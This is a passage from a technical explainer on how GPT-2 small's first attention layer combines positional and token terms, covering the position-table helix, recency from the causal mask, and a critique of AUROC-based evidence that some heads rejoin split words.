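where the matrix determines the height $r$ and the phase $\varphi$. The wave peaks at a distance of $\varphi/\omega$. With $\varphi = 0$ the peak is at the current token itself, and with $\varphi = \omega$ it is one position back. One fixed matrix therefore gives the same preferred distance at position 50 and at position 500, although the model has only absolute positions to work with.

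In the simplest case, no matrix sits between the two position vectors. *Position Information in Transformers* cites a proof that the plain dot product of two sine and cosine vectors from the original transformer depends only on the distance between their positions. A trained matrix need not be a rotation, and the less it resembles one, the more the preferred distance drifts over the course of the text. Rotary position encoding avoids this drift by applying the rotation directly, whereas GPT-2 had to learn embeddings and matrices that work together.

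The choice of $c$ matters more for $T^{pp}$ than for $T^{p}$. Subtracting $c$ from the position embeddings adds $-c\,W^{QK}p_j^{\top}$ to the numerator, plus amounts that are the same for every context position. This term can change the shape of any one curve, so a bump near position 500 in the curve for $i = 500$ is weak evidence of a preference for nearby tokens. But the term is the same for every current position, so it cannot create a peak that moves with the current token. Comparing curves for several current positions can therefore test for this preference, and Kamoda and colleagues plot $T^{pp}$ for all 12 heads at positions 50, 500 and 1,000.

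### The helix in GPT-2's position table

The waves come from the shape of the position table. In the LessWrong forum post *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) analysed the table using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The vectors have 768 coordinates, but three directions account for about 90 per cent of their variance in GPT-2 small. Plotted in these directions, the positions lie in order along a helix.

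Yedidia examined nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five trained by Stanford, and found a clear helix in all but GPT-2 XL, where the shape was much less distinct. The Stanford helices have more loops and are less regular than OpenAI's. In OpenAI's models, the first hundred or so positions lie off the curve, and leaving them out raises the share of variance that three directions explain.

A helix combines a circle with a straight line, so the position embeddings are roughly

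$$p_j \approx \bar p + \kappa j\,a + A\,(\cos\omega j\; u + \sin\omega j\; v)$$

Here $a$ is the direction of the axis, $u$ and $v$ span the plane of the circle, $\kappa$ is the advance per position, and $A$ is the radius. This shape fits the two patterns in the scores. The circle produces the wave in $T^{pp}$, by the calculation above. The axis produces a steady rise in $T^{p}$, because the product of $b^{QK}$ with $\kappa j\,a$ is proportional to $j$. The circle would also add a wave to $T^{p}$ unless $b^{QK}$ were nearly perpendicular to its plane. Since $T^{p}$ rises steadily in heads 1 and 7, the product of $b^{QK}$ with the axis term in those heads is presumably much larger than its product with the circle term.

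Why training produces a helix is an open question. One reader of Yedidia's post suggested that a helix makes "look back $N$ tokens" easy to express. Moving $N$ steps along a helix takes the same rotation and the same shift from any starting point, so one set of parameters works at every position. A straight line also has this property, but fitting 1,024 well-separated points on a line requires some very long vectors, and layer normalisation would remove most of the differences in length. A helix keeps the points apart without placing any of them far from the origin. The argument is plausible, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

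### What the softmax does to the wave

A single wave is an imperfect measure of nearness because its peaks repeat. The original transformer avoids this by combining many frequencies, with wavelengths from about 6 positions to tens of thousands, so that the peaks line up only at short distances. A helix has essentially one frequency, so if its wave repeats every 200 positions, the tokens 200 and 400 positions back get as high a $T^{pp}$ as the current token.

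Even a small slope in $T^{p}$ solves this problem. In an invented example, the current token is at position 500, and the head has a wave of $10\cos(2\pi(i-j)/200)$ and a slope of 0.2 points per position. The slope makes little difference between neighbours, but over 200 positions it adds up to 40 points, or a factor of about 148 in the attention weight. The peak 200 positions back therefore gets less than one per cent of the weight of the nearest peak.

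The table shows how much attention goes to the nearest positions, counting the current token, if these are the only terms in the score.

| Positional score | Nearest 20 positions | Nearest 101 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4% | 20% |
| Wave alone | 9% | 20% |
| Slope alone | 39% | 92% |
| Wave and slope | 61% | 97% |

The wave alone gives the nearest 101 positions no more attention than they would get if attention were uniform, because the rest goes to the distant peaks. Combined with the slope, the wave considerably sharpens the preference for the last few dozen tokens.

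This matches what Kamoda and colleagues found when they applied the softmax to the sum of GPT-2's two positional terms. The weight concentrates on nearby tokens, and the wave almost disappears further back.

Heads 1 and 7 have similar positional terms, but the positional prediction resembles the attention weights on real text in head 7 and not in head 1, because token terms dominate in head 1. When the current token is at position 500, head 1's $T^{pp}$ stays between about −40 and 0 across most positions, whereas its $T^{ee}$ ranges from −47 to 127 on a random sample of the vocabulary. A gap of 170 points can raise a weight by a factor of more than a billion. Head 7's $T^{ee}$ has a narrower range, from −35 to 31, so position has more influence.

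Kamoda and colleagues plot the positional terms of the other ten heads in an appendix, but they mainly discuss heads 1 and 7. Their claim that the first layer is biased towards close tokens is therefore best documented for those two heads.

### Recent tokens and the previous token

To join "iens" to "_sap", a head has to attend specifically to the position just before the current one. A preference for recent tokens is much less specific. In the invented head above, the current token gets 4.1 per cent of the attention, the previous one 4.0 per cent and the one before that 3.9 per cent. The rising slope always gives the current token the most attention, so by position alone "iens" attends to itself slightly more than to "_sap".

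Moving the peak of the wave one step back would barely help single out the previous position. Near its peak, a wave of height 10 that repeats every 200 positions changes by only 0.005 points from one position to the next. Singling out one position requires much faster waves or some other sharp feature in the position table. The helix has neither, but the tenth of the variance outside the three main directions could contain one.

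Token terms can raise the share of attention on "_sap" from 4 per cent to half. Its token terms would have to exceed those of every other visible token by about 25 points, which is within the range of $T^{ee}$ in head 7. The positional terms would then mainly keep the head from attending to an equally suitable token hundreds of positions back.

Some heads in later layers of GPT-2 small attend mostly to the previous token. Several of them, in the second to fourth layers, give higher scores to later positions but lower the score of any token that matches the current one. The current token always matches itself, so its score drops below the previous token's, which is then the highest. One sign of this mechanism is that the head tends to miss the previous token when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the previous token's score is lowered too.

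A head in the fifth layer is far more precise. On average, it gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. Averaging the position table in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share one vector, leaves this head's attention pattern nearly unchanged, so its precision does not come directly from the table. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers, however, disrupts the pattern. The head must therefore get fine-grained information about order from what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, and the causal mask gives that information a direction.

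### Recency from the causal mask

The causal mask can create a preference for nearby tokens without any position embeddings. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the mask can produce position-dependent patterns in attention scores without any trained parameters, and that these patterns tend to favour pairs of nearby tokens. This could be an alternative explanation for the preference in GPT-2.

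The mask cannot explain the first layer's scores. The model computes each of these scores from two input vectors that have not yet passed through attention, and the mask only determines which scores are used. A rising $T^{p}$ favours recent tokens only when the mask is applied, but the rise itself has to come from the parameters.

From the second layer on, the vector at each position already contains a mixture of the tokens up to that point, and the mixtures at neighbouring positions contain nearly the same tokens. Suppose a head averages all visible tokens evenly and their vectors are equally long and perpendicular to each other. Then the averages of the first $m$ and the first $n$ vectors, with $m<n$, have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{m/n}$. For $n=500$, this is 0.999 when $m=499$, 0.71 when $m=250$, and 0.1 when $m=5$. A later head that gives similar vectors high scores will therefore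 favour nearby positions.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, studied this effect in small six-layer models. They trained the models without position embeddings on four tasks that depend on order, such as reversing a string of digits. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier positions had the more similar vector, where chance would give 0.5. This fraction was between 0.47 and 0.58 for the token embeddings. After the first layer, it was at least 0.97 in untrained models and between 0.80 and 0.95 in trained ones. The effect disappeared when the initial parameters were unusually large, and the strings of about 20 characters are very different from GPT-2's texts. Still, the effect appears before any training, so a preference for nearby tokens in GPT-2's later layers need not come from its position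 table.

Over many layers, the mask also favours the first token over nearby ones. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced how much each input token contributes to a position after several rounds of attention. If each of three positions attends evenly to itself and everything before it, the third position contains equal parts of all three tokens after one layer. After two layers, the shares of the first, second and third tokens are 61, 28 and 11 per cent, because the second and third positions also carry part of the first token. Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows. A penalty on distance within each layer, as in ALiBi, counteracts this.

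The result of Kim and colleagues concerns scores within a layer, while Wu and colleagues add up influence over all layers, so the two results do not contradict each other. The proof by Wu and colleagues also leaves out residual connections, which add each layer's output to the residual stream. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) shows that restoring these connections gives the last token a direct route to the output. If attention supplies a share $\alpha$ of the mixture in each of $H$ layers, a share of $(1-\alpha)^H$ travels along this route without passing through attention. With 12 layers and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 28 per cent. The effect exists before training, but it favours only the last token, not its neighbours.

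*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) models how the mask, residual connections and position encoding together affect the influence of each input token. It often predicts a U-shaped curve, with influence high at both ends of the text and low in the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and data set, its predictions were about 85 per cent closer to the measured influence than those of two simpler calculations, one of which ignored residual connections. In GPT-2, the first-layer slope of $T^{p}$ would be part of the position encoding's contribution, and it counteracts the mask's bias towards the start of the text.

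## Token terms and the pairs of tokens each head favours

The token terms $T^{ee}$ and $T^{e}$ must pick out "_sap" among the tokens near "iens", since a preference for recent positions cannot. $T^{ee}$ depends on both tokens, and $T^{e}$ depends only on the context token.

### Reading a row of the table

In a head's $T^{ee}$ table, each of the 50,257 rows belongs to a current token and each column to a context token. Reading the row for a current token, such as "iens", means sorting the whole vocabulary by the values in that row. Dividing by $\sigma_j$ can change the order because $\sigma_j$ differs between context tokens, while dividing by $\sigma_i$ does not, because it is the same positive number across the row.

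Kamoda and colleagues took words and names that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into two tokens, used the second token of each as the current token, and ranked every possible context token. For "iens", "_sap" ranks first in both head 4 and head 7. In head 7, "Al", as in "Aliens", ranks second and "_al" ranks fifth. For "tarian", the top two in head 4 are "Liber" and "_Liber", and for "yo", "Tok" ranks first in heads 3 and 7.

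Pairs of whole words show the same pattern. In head 7, "_Albert" ranks first for "_Einstein". For "_Korea", the top four are "_North", "North", "_South" and "South". For "_chloride", "_aluminum" ranks first, and "_copper", "_vinyl", "_sodium" and "_platinum" are all in the top eight. For "_Jackson", the top five are the first names of Michael, Peter and Jesse Jackson, with and without a leading space. The main text and the appendix list these five in different orders, with "_Peter" first in one and "_Michael" first in the other.

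Such ranks would rarely occur by chance. If each row were ordered randomly, "_sap" would rank first for "iens" in at least one of the 12 heads about once in 4,200 tries.

### Heads that favour repeats

Kamoda and colleagues also drew each head's table as a heatmap for a random sample of tokens. Some heatmaps have a clear line along the diagonal, where the current token and the context token are the same. In head 1's table, the highest values lie on this line. When the current token is "iens", head 1 most favours "iens" itself, which doesn't help find "_sap". Head 7 has no such line, and its high values are scattered across the table. Kamoda and colleagues conclude that heads with a diagonal line are less likely to contribute to detokenization.

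The LessWrong post *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies three first-layer heads that attend to repeats, and they do so in different ways:

- Head 1 attends to nearby copies of the current token, and its attention fades quickly with distance.
- Head 5 spreads its attention almost evenly over all copies. If a token occurs at positions 200 and 500, each gets about half of the attention from position 500. Some very common tokens, such as the comma, the full stop and "_and", seem to form one group for this head.
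- Head 10 gives about a quarter of its attention to repeats, and only to nearby ones.

A test in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) supports this description of head 1. The test used sequences of random tokens in which every token recurs after 100 positions. Head 1 of the first layer was among the three heads in the model that attended most from a token to its earlier copy. Random sequences contain no familiar phrases, so this attention has to come from the match between the two tokens, as the diagonal predicts. Head 10 did not stand out in this test, but on web text it attended to the earlier copy when the current token was a repeated name.

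An earlier copy of the current token has the same token embedding, so attending to it adds information only about where the word occurred before. Some units in the first layer's MLP appear to use this information. *Duplicate token neurons* reports that in one of them, copies 100 positions back on average raise the activation by about 1.0. This unit tends to respond to key terms that recur perhaps once a paragraph.

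A head with a diagonal in its token term can also favour other pairs of tokens. Heads 1 and 5 both attend mainly to repeated tokens, but for "_Obama", the token "_Barack" ranks third in head 1 and fifth in head 5. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles, so a label such as "repeated-token head" describes a head's most visible behaviour and may leave out its other roles.

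### The bigram test

To compare heads across the whole vocabulary, Kamoda and colleagues used bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens. They counted bigrams in OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages modelled on GPT-2's training data, and checked whether the tokens that often precede a given current token also have high values in its row.

The measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For the current token "iens", the calculation lowers a threshold step by step, starting above every value in the row. At each step, the true positive rate is the share of occurrences of "iens" in the corpus whose preceding token has a $T^{ee}$ above the threshold. Kamoda and colleagues do not define the false positive rate, but the natural counterpart is the share of all vocabulary entries above the threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false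 positive rate.

This area is the probability that a positive example gets a higher score than a negative one (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*). Here, it is the probability that the token in front of a randomly chosen "iens" has a higher $T^{ee}$ than a token drawn at random from the vocabulary.

An invented vocabulary of five tokens shows the calculation. Suppose "iens" occurs ten times, and the row for "iens" looks like this:

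| Context token | $T^{ee}$ | Times directly before "iens" | Chance of beating a random entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| _sap | 30 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Al | 25 | 3 | 0.7 |
| _the | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| _of | 5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| _green | −5 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last column treats a tie as half a win. Its average, weighted by the counts so that frequent bigrams matter more than rare ones, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.80.

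For the real "iens", the AUROC is 0.90 in head 7 and 0.57 in head 1. Kamoda and colleagues average this value over all current tokens to get one number for each head. The table below lists these averages alongside the number of example pairs from each head in their appendix and an independent grouping of the heads. The grouping comes from another LessWrong post, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, and is based on how each head distributes its attention over positions and which tokens it favours.

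| Head | Mean AUROC | Example pairs | Role in *Contextual attention heads* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | 22 | known sequences of tokens |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0 | uncertain |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0 | broad context |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0 | broad context |
| 4 | 0.69 | 3 | known sequences of tokens |
| 3 | 0.63 | 4 | known sequences of tokens |
| 10 | 0.62 | 2 | broad context, some repeats |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0 | broad context |
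| 8 | 0.44 | 0 | broad context |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2 | repeats |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0 | broad context |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1 | repeats |

A random table would get an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, the tokens that usually precede the current token tend to have lower values than arbitrary vocabulary entries. In head 5, the arbitrary entry has the higher value about 71 per cent of the time. The table still contains information about the corpus, because reversing its order would give an AUROC of about 0.71.

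The diagonal contributes only one of the 50,257 entries in each row, so it has almost no effect on the area and cannot explain the low values of heads 1 and 5. Common predecessors must score lower than arbitrary tokens in the other entries, and Kamoda and colleagues do not discuss why.

The evidence that head 7 favours common bigrams is good. It has the highest AUROC and most of the examples, and *Contextual attention heads* places it among the three heads that attend mainly to the last five tokens and detect known sequences. The other two heads in that group, 3 and 4, rank only sixth and fifth by AUROC. Heads 11, 6 and 0 rank above them but have no example pairs. Either heads 11, 6 and 0 favour common bigrams in a way the examples don't show, or a head can have a high AUROC without having learned particular pairs.

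### A preference for rare tokens

Kamoda and colleagues compare each token's $T^{e}$ with its frequency in OpenWebText, which they use as a rough guide to how informative the token is. The Spearman correlation, which runs from 1 when two rankings are identical to −1 when they are opposite, is −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1. Rare tokens therefore tend to have a higher $T^{e}$ than common ones, especially in head 7.

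This preference makes sense for a head that gathers information from nearby tokens, because "_sap" narrows down the meaning of a passage far more than "_the" does. Since $T^{e}$ is the same for every current token, it can help a head ignore uninformative tokens but not match two particular fragments.

As with $T^{p}$, moving a constant vector $c$ between the position and token embeddings does not change this ranking if $\sigma$ is constant. However, $T^{e}$ may not include all of a head's general preference for particular tokens. If "_the" has high values in every row of $T^{ee}$, that is also a general preference, and it can counteract $T^{e}$.

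### From a high AUROC to word-building

Kamoda and colleagues treat a high AUROC as evidence that a head contributes to detokenization. One limitation they state is that single-token words don't need to be rebuilt, so the model must somehow switch the mechanism off for them. They leave the search for this switch to later work. They do not raise the objections that follow.

#### Common tokens

Token frequency alone could produce a high AUROC. The token before a randomly chosen occurrence is usually common, because common tokens fill most of the text, while a token drawn at random from the vocabulary is usually rare. A table that favours common tokens in every row would therefore have a high AUROC even if it contained no information about pairs.

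A rough calculation shows how well. Assume that the $k$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, a rule of thumb known as Zipf's law, and that every current token has the same mix of predecessors. A table that ranks context tokens by frequency alone then gets

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{50{,}257}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{11.4} \approx 0.91$$

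This is higher than head 7's 0.88. The reverse order, with rare tokens first, would get 0.09, so a mild preference for rare tokens could also account for the values below 0.5. Real predecessors depend on the current token (a fragment such as "iens" follows a very specific set of tokens), so the true value for a frequency-only table is probably lower than 0.91. We would need to know that value to judge the 0.88.

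The same problem arises in network research on link prediction, the task of telling real links between nodes from random pairs of unconnected nodes. A node with many links appears in many of the real pairs but in few of the random ones. Aiyappa and colleagues tested a score that multiplies the two nodes' numbers of links. Over 90 networks, it reached an average AUROC of 0.83 and beat half of the 26 methods compared. They then drew the unconnected pairs so that well-linked nodes appeared as often as in the real pairs. The score's AUROC fell to 0.54, the lowest of all. Several other methods also changed rank, including one that rose from 14th to 2nd and another that fell from 2nd to 10th.

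Bigrams have a direction, as hyperlinks do, so hyperlinks are a closer parallel. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026) reports that a method based only on numbers of links scored 0.976 against random pairs, 0.665 after a general correction, and 0.550 when each false link kept the source page of a real link and had a target about as popular as the real one. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026) cites later work that traces this kind of bias to how researchers build the test, whatever the scoring method.

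The same correction would work for GPT-2. Each row already fixes the current token, so the only change needed would be to draw the comparison token in proportion to its frequency in the corpus. A table based on frequency alone would then score 0.5 in the simplified case above, and a higher score would suggest that a head contains information about pairs. As in link prediction, the ranking of the heads might change.

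There is also evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that a general preference for common tokens drives the test. According to *Contextual attention heads*, head 6 favours keywords, while head 8 favours stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of". Head 8 should therefore do better than head 6 if the objection is right, but head 6 has an AUROC of 0.79 and head 8 only 0.44. This evidence is not conclusive, because these preferences concern the whole score, including $T^{e}$ and $T^{pe}$, whereas the test uses $T^{ee}$ alone.

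#### The choice of split

The choice of $c$ can also change a head's AUROC, because it can reorder the context tokens within a row of $T^{ee}$. In head 7, where $T^{e}$ favours rare tokens, $T^{ee}$ might contain an opposite preference for common ones. The two preferences would partly cancel in the full score, but only the one in $T^{ee}$ would count in the test.

The control repeats the test with centred token embeddings. If "_sap" stays at the top and head 7 keeps its lead, neither result depends on the split that training happened to produce.

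#### Dependence on a corpus

The AUROC requires bigram counts, so the ranking of heads depends on OpenWebText as well as on GPT-2's parameters. Repeating the test with counts from very different text, such as legal documents or chemistry papers, would show how much the ranking changes with the corpus.

The attention that a high entry produces also depends on the other tokens in the context, because they all contribute to the denominator of the softmax. For this reason, *Positional kernels of attention heads* argues that even an analysis of the first layer needs some information about typical text. *Contextual attention heads* does not establish how large an entry has to be before the model can distinguish a particular bigram.

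#### Names and phrases

Most of the published pairs are not split words. Of the 34 in the appendix, 30 join two whole words, as in "_Albert _Einstein", and the other four all spell "Tokyo". The shorter list in the main text has 12 pairs, seven of which are split-word pairs from "sapiens", "aliens" and "Libertarian". Kamoda and colleagues' definition of detokenization includes two-token names, so "_Albert _Einstein" counts. But such pairs are weaker evidence that the head rejoins words the tokenizer has split, since a head that merely favours tokens that often appear side by side would pick out the same pairs.

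Byte pair encoding makes this worse. It does not merge separate words, so many of the most frequent bigrams left in a text are pairs such as "of the". A separate AUROC for bigrams inside a single word would show which heads favour fragments of the same word. It would help to run the examples through the tokenizer first. If a common word such as "_Tokyo" has its own vocabulary entry, the tokenizer does not normally split it into "_Tok" and "yo", so a high value for that pair has no effect in ordinary text.

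#### Selected examples

Kamoda and colleagues chose the words and show only an excerpt of the pairs. For "_chloride" in head 7, the excerpt lists the tokens ranked 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and omits the other three in the top eight, so readers cannot check whether those form sensible phrases. Choosing the examples cannot explain why "_sap" ranks first out of 50,257 tokens, but it hides how often the right fragment ranks far down. To measure that, one could take a random sample of all two-token words in the corpus and record the rank of each word's first fragment in every head.

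#### Tokens in the right place

A high AUROC also doesn't show where a head attends. Head 11 has the second-highest average, but *Duplicate token neurons* describes its attention as close to uniform over the whole text. In a long text, such a head would give only a small share of its attention to the token immediately before the current one, even if its token table matched common bigrams perfectly. Measuring how much attention "iens" gives to "_sap" immediately before it, and how much it gives to an unrelated token in the same place, would test both requirements at once.

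## Mixed terms and the check against attention on real text

A token's rank in the $T^{ee}$ table does not determine how much attention it gets, because the softmax acts on the sum of all six terms. The two mixed terms, $T^{pe}$ and $T^{ep}$, could make predictions based on the other four wrong, and checking whether they do requires real text.

### What a large mixed term would do

$T^{pe}$ pairs the current position with the context token. Suppose it scores "_sap" 40 points above every other token when the current position is 500, but the same as the others when the current position is 20. The head would then strongly favor "_sap" late in a text and give it no preference near the beginning, whatever the current token was. This seems unlikely to help a language model, since "_sap" means the same in both cases.

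$T^{ep}$ pairs the current token with the context position, so "iens" could favour the first ten positions of a text while a comma favoured none. More usefully, it could control how strongly each token favours recent context, since under the causal mask, values that rise with position favour recent tokens, as with $T^{p}$. If $T^{ep}$ rose steeply for "iens" and stayed flat for "_the", the head would attend to nearby tokens to find the rest of a split word and spread its attention more widely from a complete word. That would be a partial version of the switch that Kamoda and colleagues leave for later work.

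It would only be partial, because $T^{ep}$ cannot direct "iens" to the position just before it. For each current token, the numerators of $T^{ep}$ form a single list over absolute positions, which is the same whether "iens" is at position 50 or 500. A rule such as "fragments attend one position back and whole words don't" needs a term that depends on the current token and on both positions. The expansion has no such term, although $\sigma_i$ lets the current token scale $T^{pp}$ up or down.

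### Why the mixed terms could be small

Ke and colleagues had already seen nearly uniform mixed terms in BERT. A possible reason comes from Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. In an idealised version of their argument, position vectors are perpendicular to content vectors, and the query–key matrix is the sum of two parts. One part, $A$, acts only on the directions that the position vectors occupy. The other multiplies every vector by the same number $d$. In the notation for GPT-2's first layer, the numerator of $T^{pe}$ is then

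$$p_i W^{QK} e_j^{\top} = p_i A\, e_j^{\top} + d\, p_i e_j^{\top} = 0$$

The first product is zero because $A$ maps $e_j$ to zero, and the second is zero because the two vectors are perpendicular. $T^{ep}$ is zero for the same reasons. The argument needs both assumptions because a matrix could turn a position vector toward a token embedding even if the two were perpendicular.

Trained models roughly meet the assumptions. Song and Zhong averaged GPT-2's internal vectors over texts to get a vector for each position, and over positions to get a vector for each text. They subtracted the overall mean first, so no constant can move between the two parts. On OpenWebText, the cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector was about 0.05, compared with about 0.1 for a random baseline. In GPT-2's embedding tables, about 30 directions account for most of the position table, and these are nearly perpendicular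 to the main directions of the token table.

The evidence for the second assumption is weaker. Song and Zhong report the two-part structure, plus noise, in most attention heads, but the second part is a diagonal matrix whose entries need not be equal. They call the argument a heuristic. It makes small mixed terms unsurprising but does not show that any particular head has them.

### Removing one term at a time

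Kamoda and colleagues tested all six terms by removing them one at a time. They subtract a term from every score, apply the softmax again and measure how far the new attention weights are from the original ones. For $T^{ee}$, the new weights are

$$\alpha'_{i,j} = \underset{j \le i}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{s_{i,j} - T^{ee}_{i,j}}{8}\right)$$

and the contribution of $T^{ee}$ at current position $i$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

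$$C^{ee}_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha'_i \,\|\, \alpha_i) = \sum_{j=0}^{i} \alpha'_{i,j} \ln\frac{\alpha'_{i,j}}{\alpha_{i,j}}$$

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. With the new weights first, as here, it is especially sensitive to removals that shift attention to positions that originally had almost none. If the original weights are 0.99 and 0.01 and the new ones are 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 1.61. In the opposite order it would be 0.64.

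By this measure, $T^{ee}$, $T^{pp}$, $T^{p}$ and $T^{e}$ contribute most, and the two mixed terms contribute least. Kamoda and colleagues checked whether they had missed anything by concentrating on $T^{ee}$, $T^{pp}$ and $T^{p}$. They found that they had missed $T^{e}$, which led them to examine its link with token frequency. They plot each head's contributions as curves over the current position and give no averages, so "least" is a judgement from the plots.

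A low contribution does not mean that a term's values are small, because the softmax cancels any part that is the same at every context position. What counts is how much the term $T$ varies over the context. For small variations,

$$C \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{2 \times 64}$$

where the variance gives each context position its original attention weight. A standard deviation of 2 points produces a contribution of about 0.03. At 4 points it is about four times as large.

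Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, provides separate evidence about $T^{ep}$. Gibson computed positional kernels for GPT-2 small's first layer, which are the attention patterns the heads would have if every context token were the same. For a fixed $\sigma$, a kernel depends on $T^{pp}$, $T^{p}$ and $T^{ep}$, and only $T^{ep}$ can make it differ between two current tokens at the same position. Gibson found that the kernels depend only weakly on the current token. The strong switch described above, with a steep kernel for fragments and a flat one for whole words, would have made them clearly differ. A few rare fragments could still be exceptions, because neither a general description of the kernels nor a test on ordinary text would give them much weight.

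### Why the contributions do not add up

The six terms add up to the score, but their contributions to the attention weights do not add up to anything in particular. Gibson's version of the split makes the reason visible. He groups the terms by what they depend on in the context, which turns the attention weight into

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\kappa_{i,j}\, g_{i,j}}{\sum_{m=0}^{i} \kappa_{i,m}\, g_{i,m}}$$

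Here $\kappa$ is the positional kernel, and $g$ is a content factor that, for a fixed $\sigma$, comes from $T^{ee}$, $T^{pe}$ and $T^{e}$. All context positions share the denominator. Removing a term changes both the numerator and the denominator, and the size of that change depends on which other terms remain.

An example text has three tokens, "_the", "_sap" and "iens", and "iens" is the current token. In an invented head, $T^{ee}$ and $T^{e}$ are both 32 points for "_sap", and every other value is zero.

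| Terms in the score | Weight on "_the" | Weight on "_sap" | Weight on "iens" | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0003 | 0.9993 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Without $T^{ee}$ | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.11 |
| Without $T^{e}$ | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.11 |
| Without both | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 4.24 |

The separate contributions sum to 0.21, about a twentieth of the effect of removing both terms. Either term alone keeps nearly all the attention on "_sap", so removing only one changes little. A low contribution in the removal test can therefore mean either that a term has little effect or that another term duplicates its effect.

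The two terms can also cancel each other. If $T^{ee}$ adds 32 points to the score for "_sap" and $T^{pe}$ subtracts 32, attention is uniform. Removing $T^{ee}$ alone gives a divergence of 0.36, removing $T^{pe}$ alone gives 0.92, and removing both gives zero. Moving a constant vector $c$ between the position and token embeddings creates such a cancelling pair, which can make both terms look important even though the model's attention has not changed.

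So the low ranking of the mixed terms holds for the particular embeddings that training produced, and a different $c$ could change it. Removing terms in groups would avoid this problem. For constant $\sigma$, removing either $T^{ee} + T^{pe} + T^{e}$ or $T^{pp} + T^{ep} + T^{p}$ gives the same divergence for every $c$. Kamoda and colleagues report results only for removing single terms.

### Attention at position 500

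A more direct check is to predict the attention weights from some of the terms and compare the predictions with the real weights. Kamoda and colleagues ran texts from OpenWebText through the first layer, recorded the attention weights from position 500 to the last few positions, and combined them across texts. They compared these weights with the softmax of $T^{pp} + T^{p}$, which leaves out the four terms that contain a token embedding.

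The two curves have a similar shape in head 7, both showing high attention to the nearest tokens. They differ in head 1 because $T^{ee}$ outweighs the position terms and the real head attends mostly to the current token.

The agreement in head 7 is not exact, because the real head attends more to the immediately preceding token than the position terms predict. The English paper labels the predicted and observed curves inconsistently, but *言語モデルのパラメータから探る Detokenizationメカニズム* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Japanese account of the same work, makes clear which is which.

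That difference is more informative than the agreement, because averaging over many texts hides most of the tokens' effect. Suppose a head can attend to only two positions, and position alone would give the nearer one 80 per cent of the attention. The token at each position then multiplies that position's share by 1 or 9, with equal probability, and the shares are rescaled to sum to 100 per cent. In a single text, the nearer position gets 31, 80 or 97 per cent. The average over texts is 72 per cent, not far from the 80 per cent predicted from position alone, although the tokens make a large difference in half of the texts.

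Token effects remain after this averaging only if they favour the same relative position across texts. In head 1 they do, because the current token always matches itself. In head 7, tokens that commonly precede the current token tend to have a high $T^{ee}$, and in real text one of them often comes directly before it. We would expect the extra attention to the previous position if $T^{ee}$ and the position terms worked together, as the detokenization account requires. It doesn't show that the head is joining split words, since pairs of whole words would produce the same excess. Averaging only over places where the current token is a fragment would help to distinguish split words from pairs of whole words.

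### How much works without running the model

Both checks require some inference, although the subtitle of the English paper by Kamoda and colleagues refers to understanding the first stage of inference "without inference". The removal test uses the original attention weights for particular texts, and the comparison at position 500 uses attention weights from OpenWebText. Computing these weights requires running text through the first layer's attention, but not through the later layers.

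The parameters alone determine the values of the terms. They even provide a warning sign for head 1, where the range of $T^{ee}$ is much wider than in head 7. But how much attention a term controls also depends on the softmax denominator, and therefore on the text.

For some heads, very little text may be enough to estimate the denominator. Gibson argues that it is nearly constant when a head's attention is spread widely and depends only weakly on content, because the denominator then averages over many tokens. He therefore measures the denominators of six such heads on a single "calibration text" and calculates everything else from the model's parameters. With "the" as the current token, he found neurons in the first layer's MLP that respond to properties of the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method also finds neurons that were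 not active on the calibration text.

The shortcut has limits even in those six heads. The denominators vary most in heads 0, 6 and 8, which emphasise stopwords to varying degrees, and computer code produces outliers in heads 6 and 8 because it has an unusual share of stopwords. Heads 1 and 7 are not among the six. Head 7 concentrates on the last few tokens, so changing one word can alter its denominator considerably, and a calibration text would be a poor substitute for the text itself.

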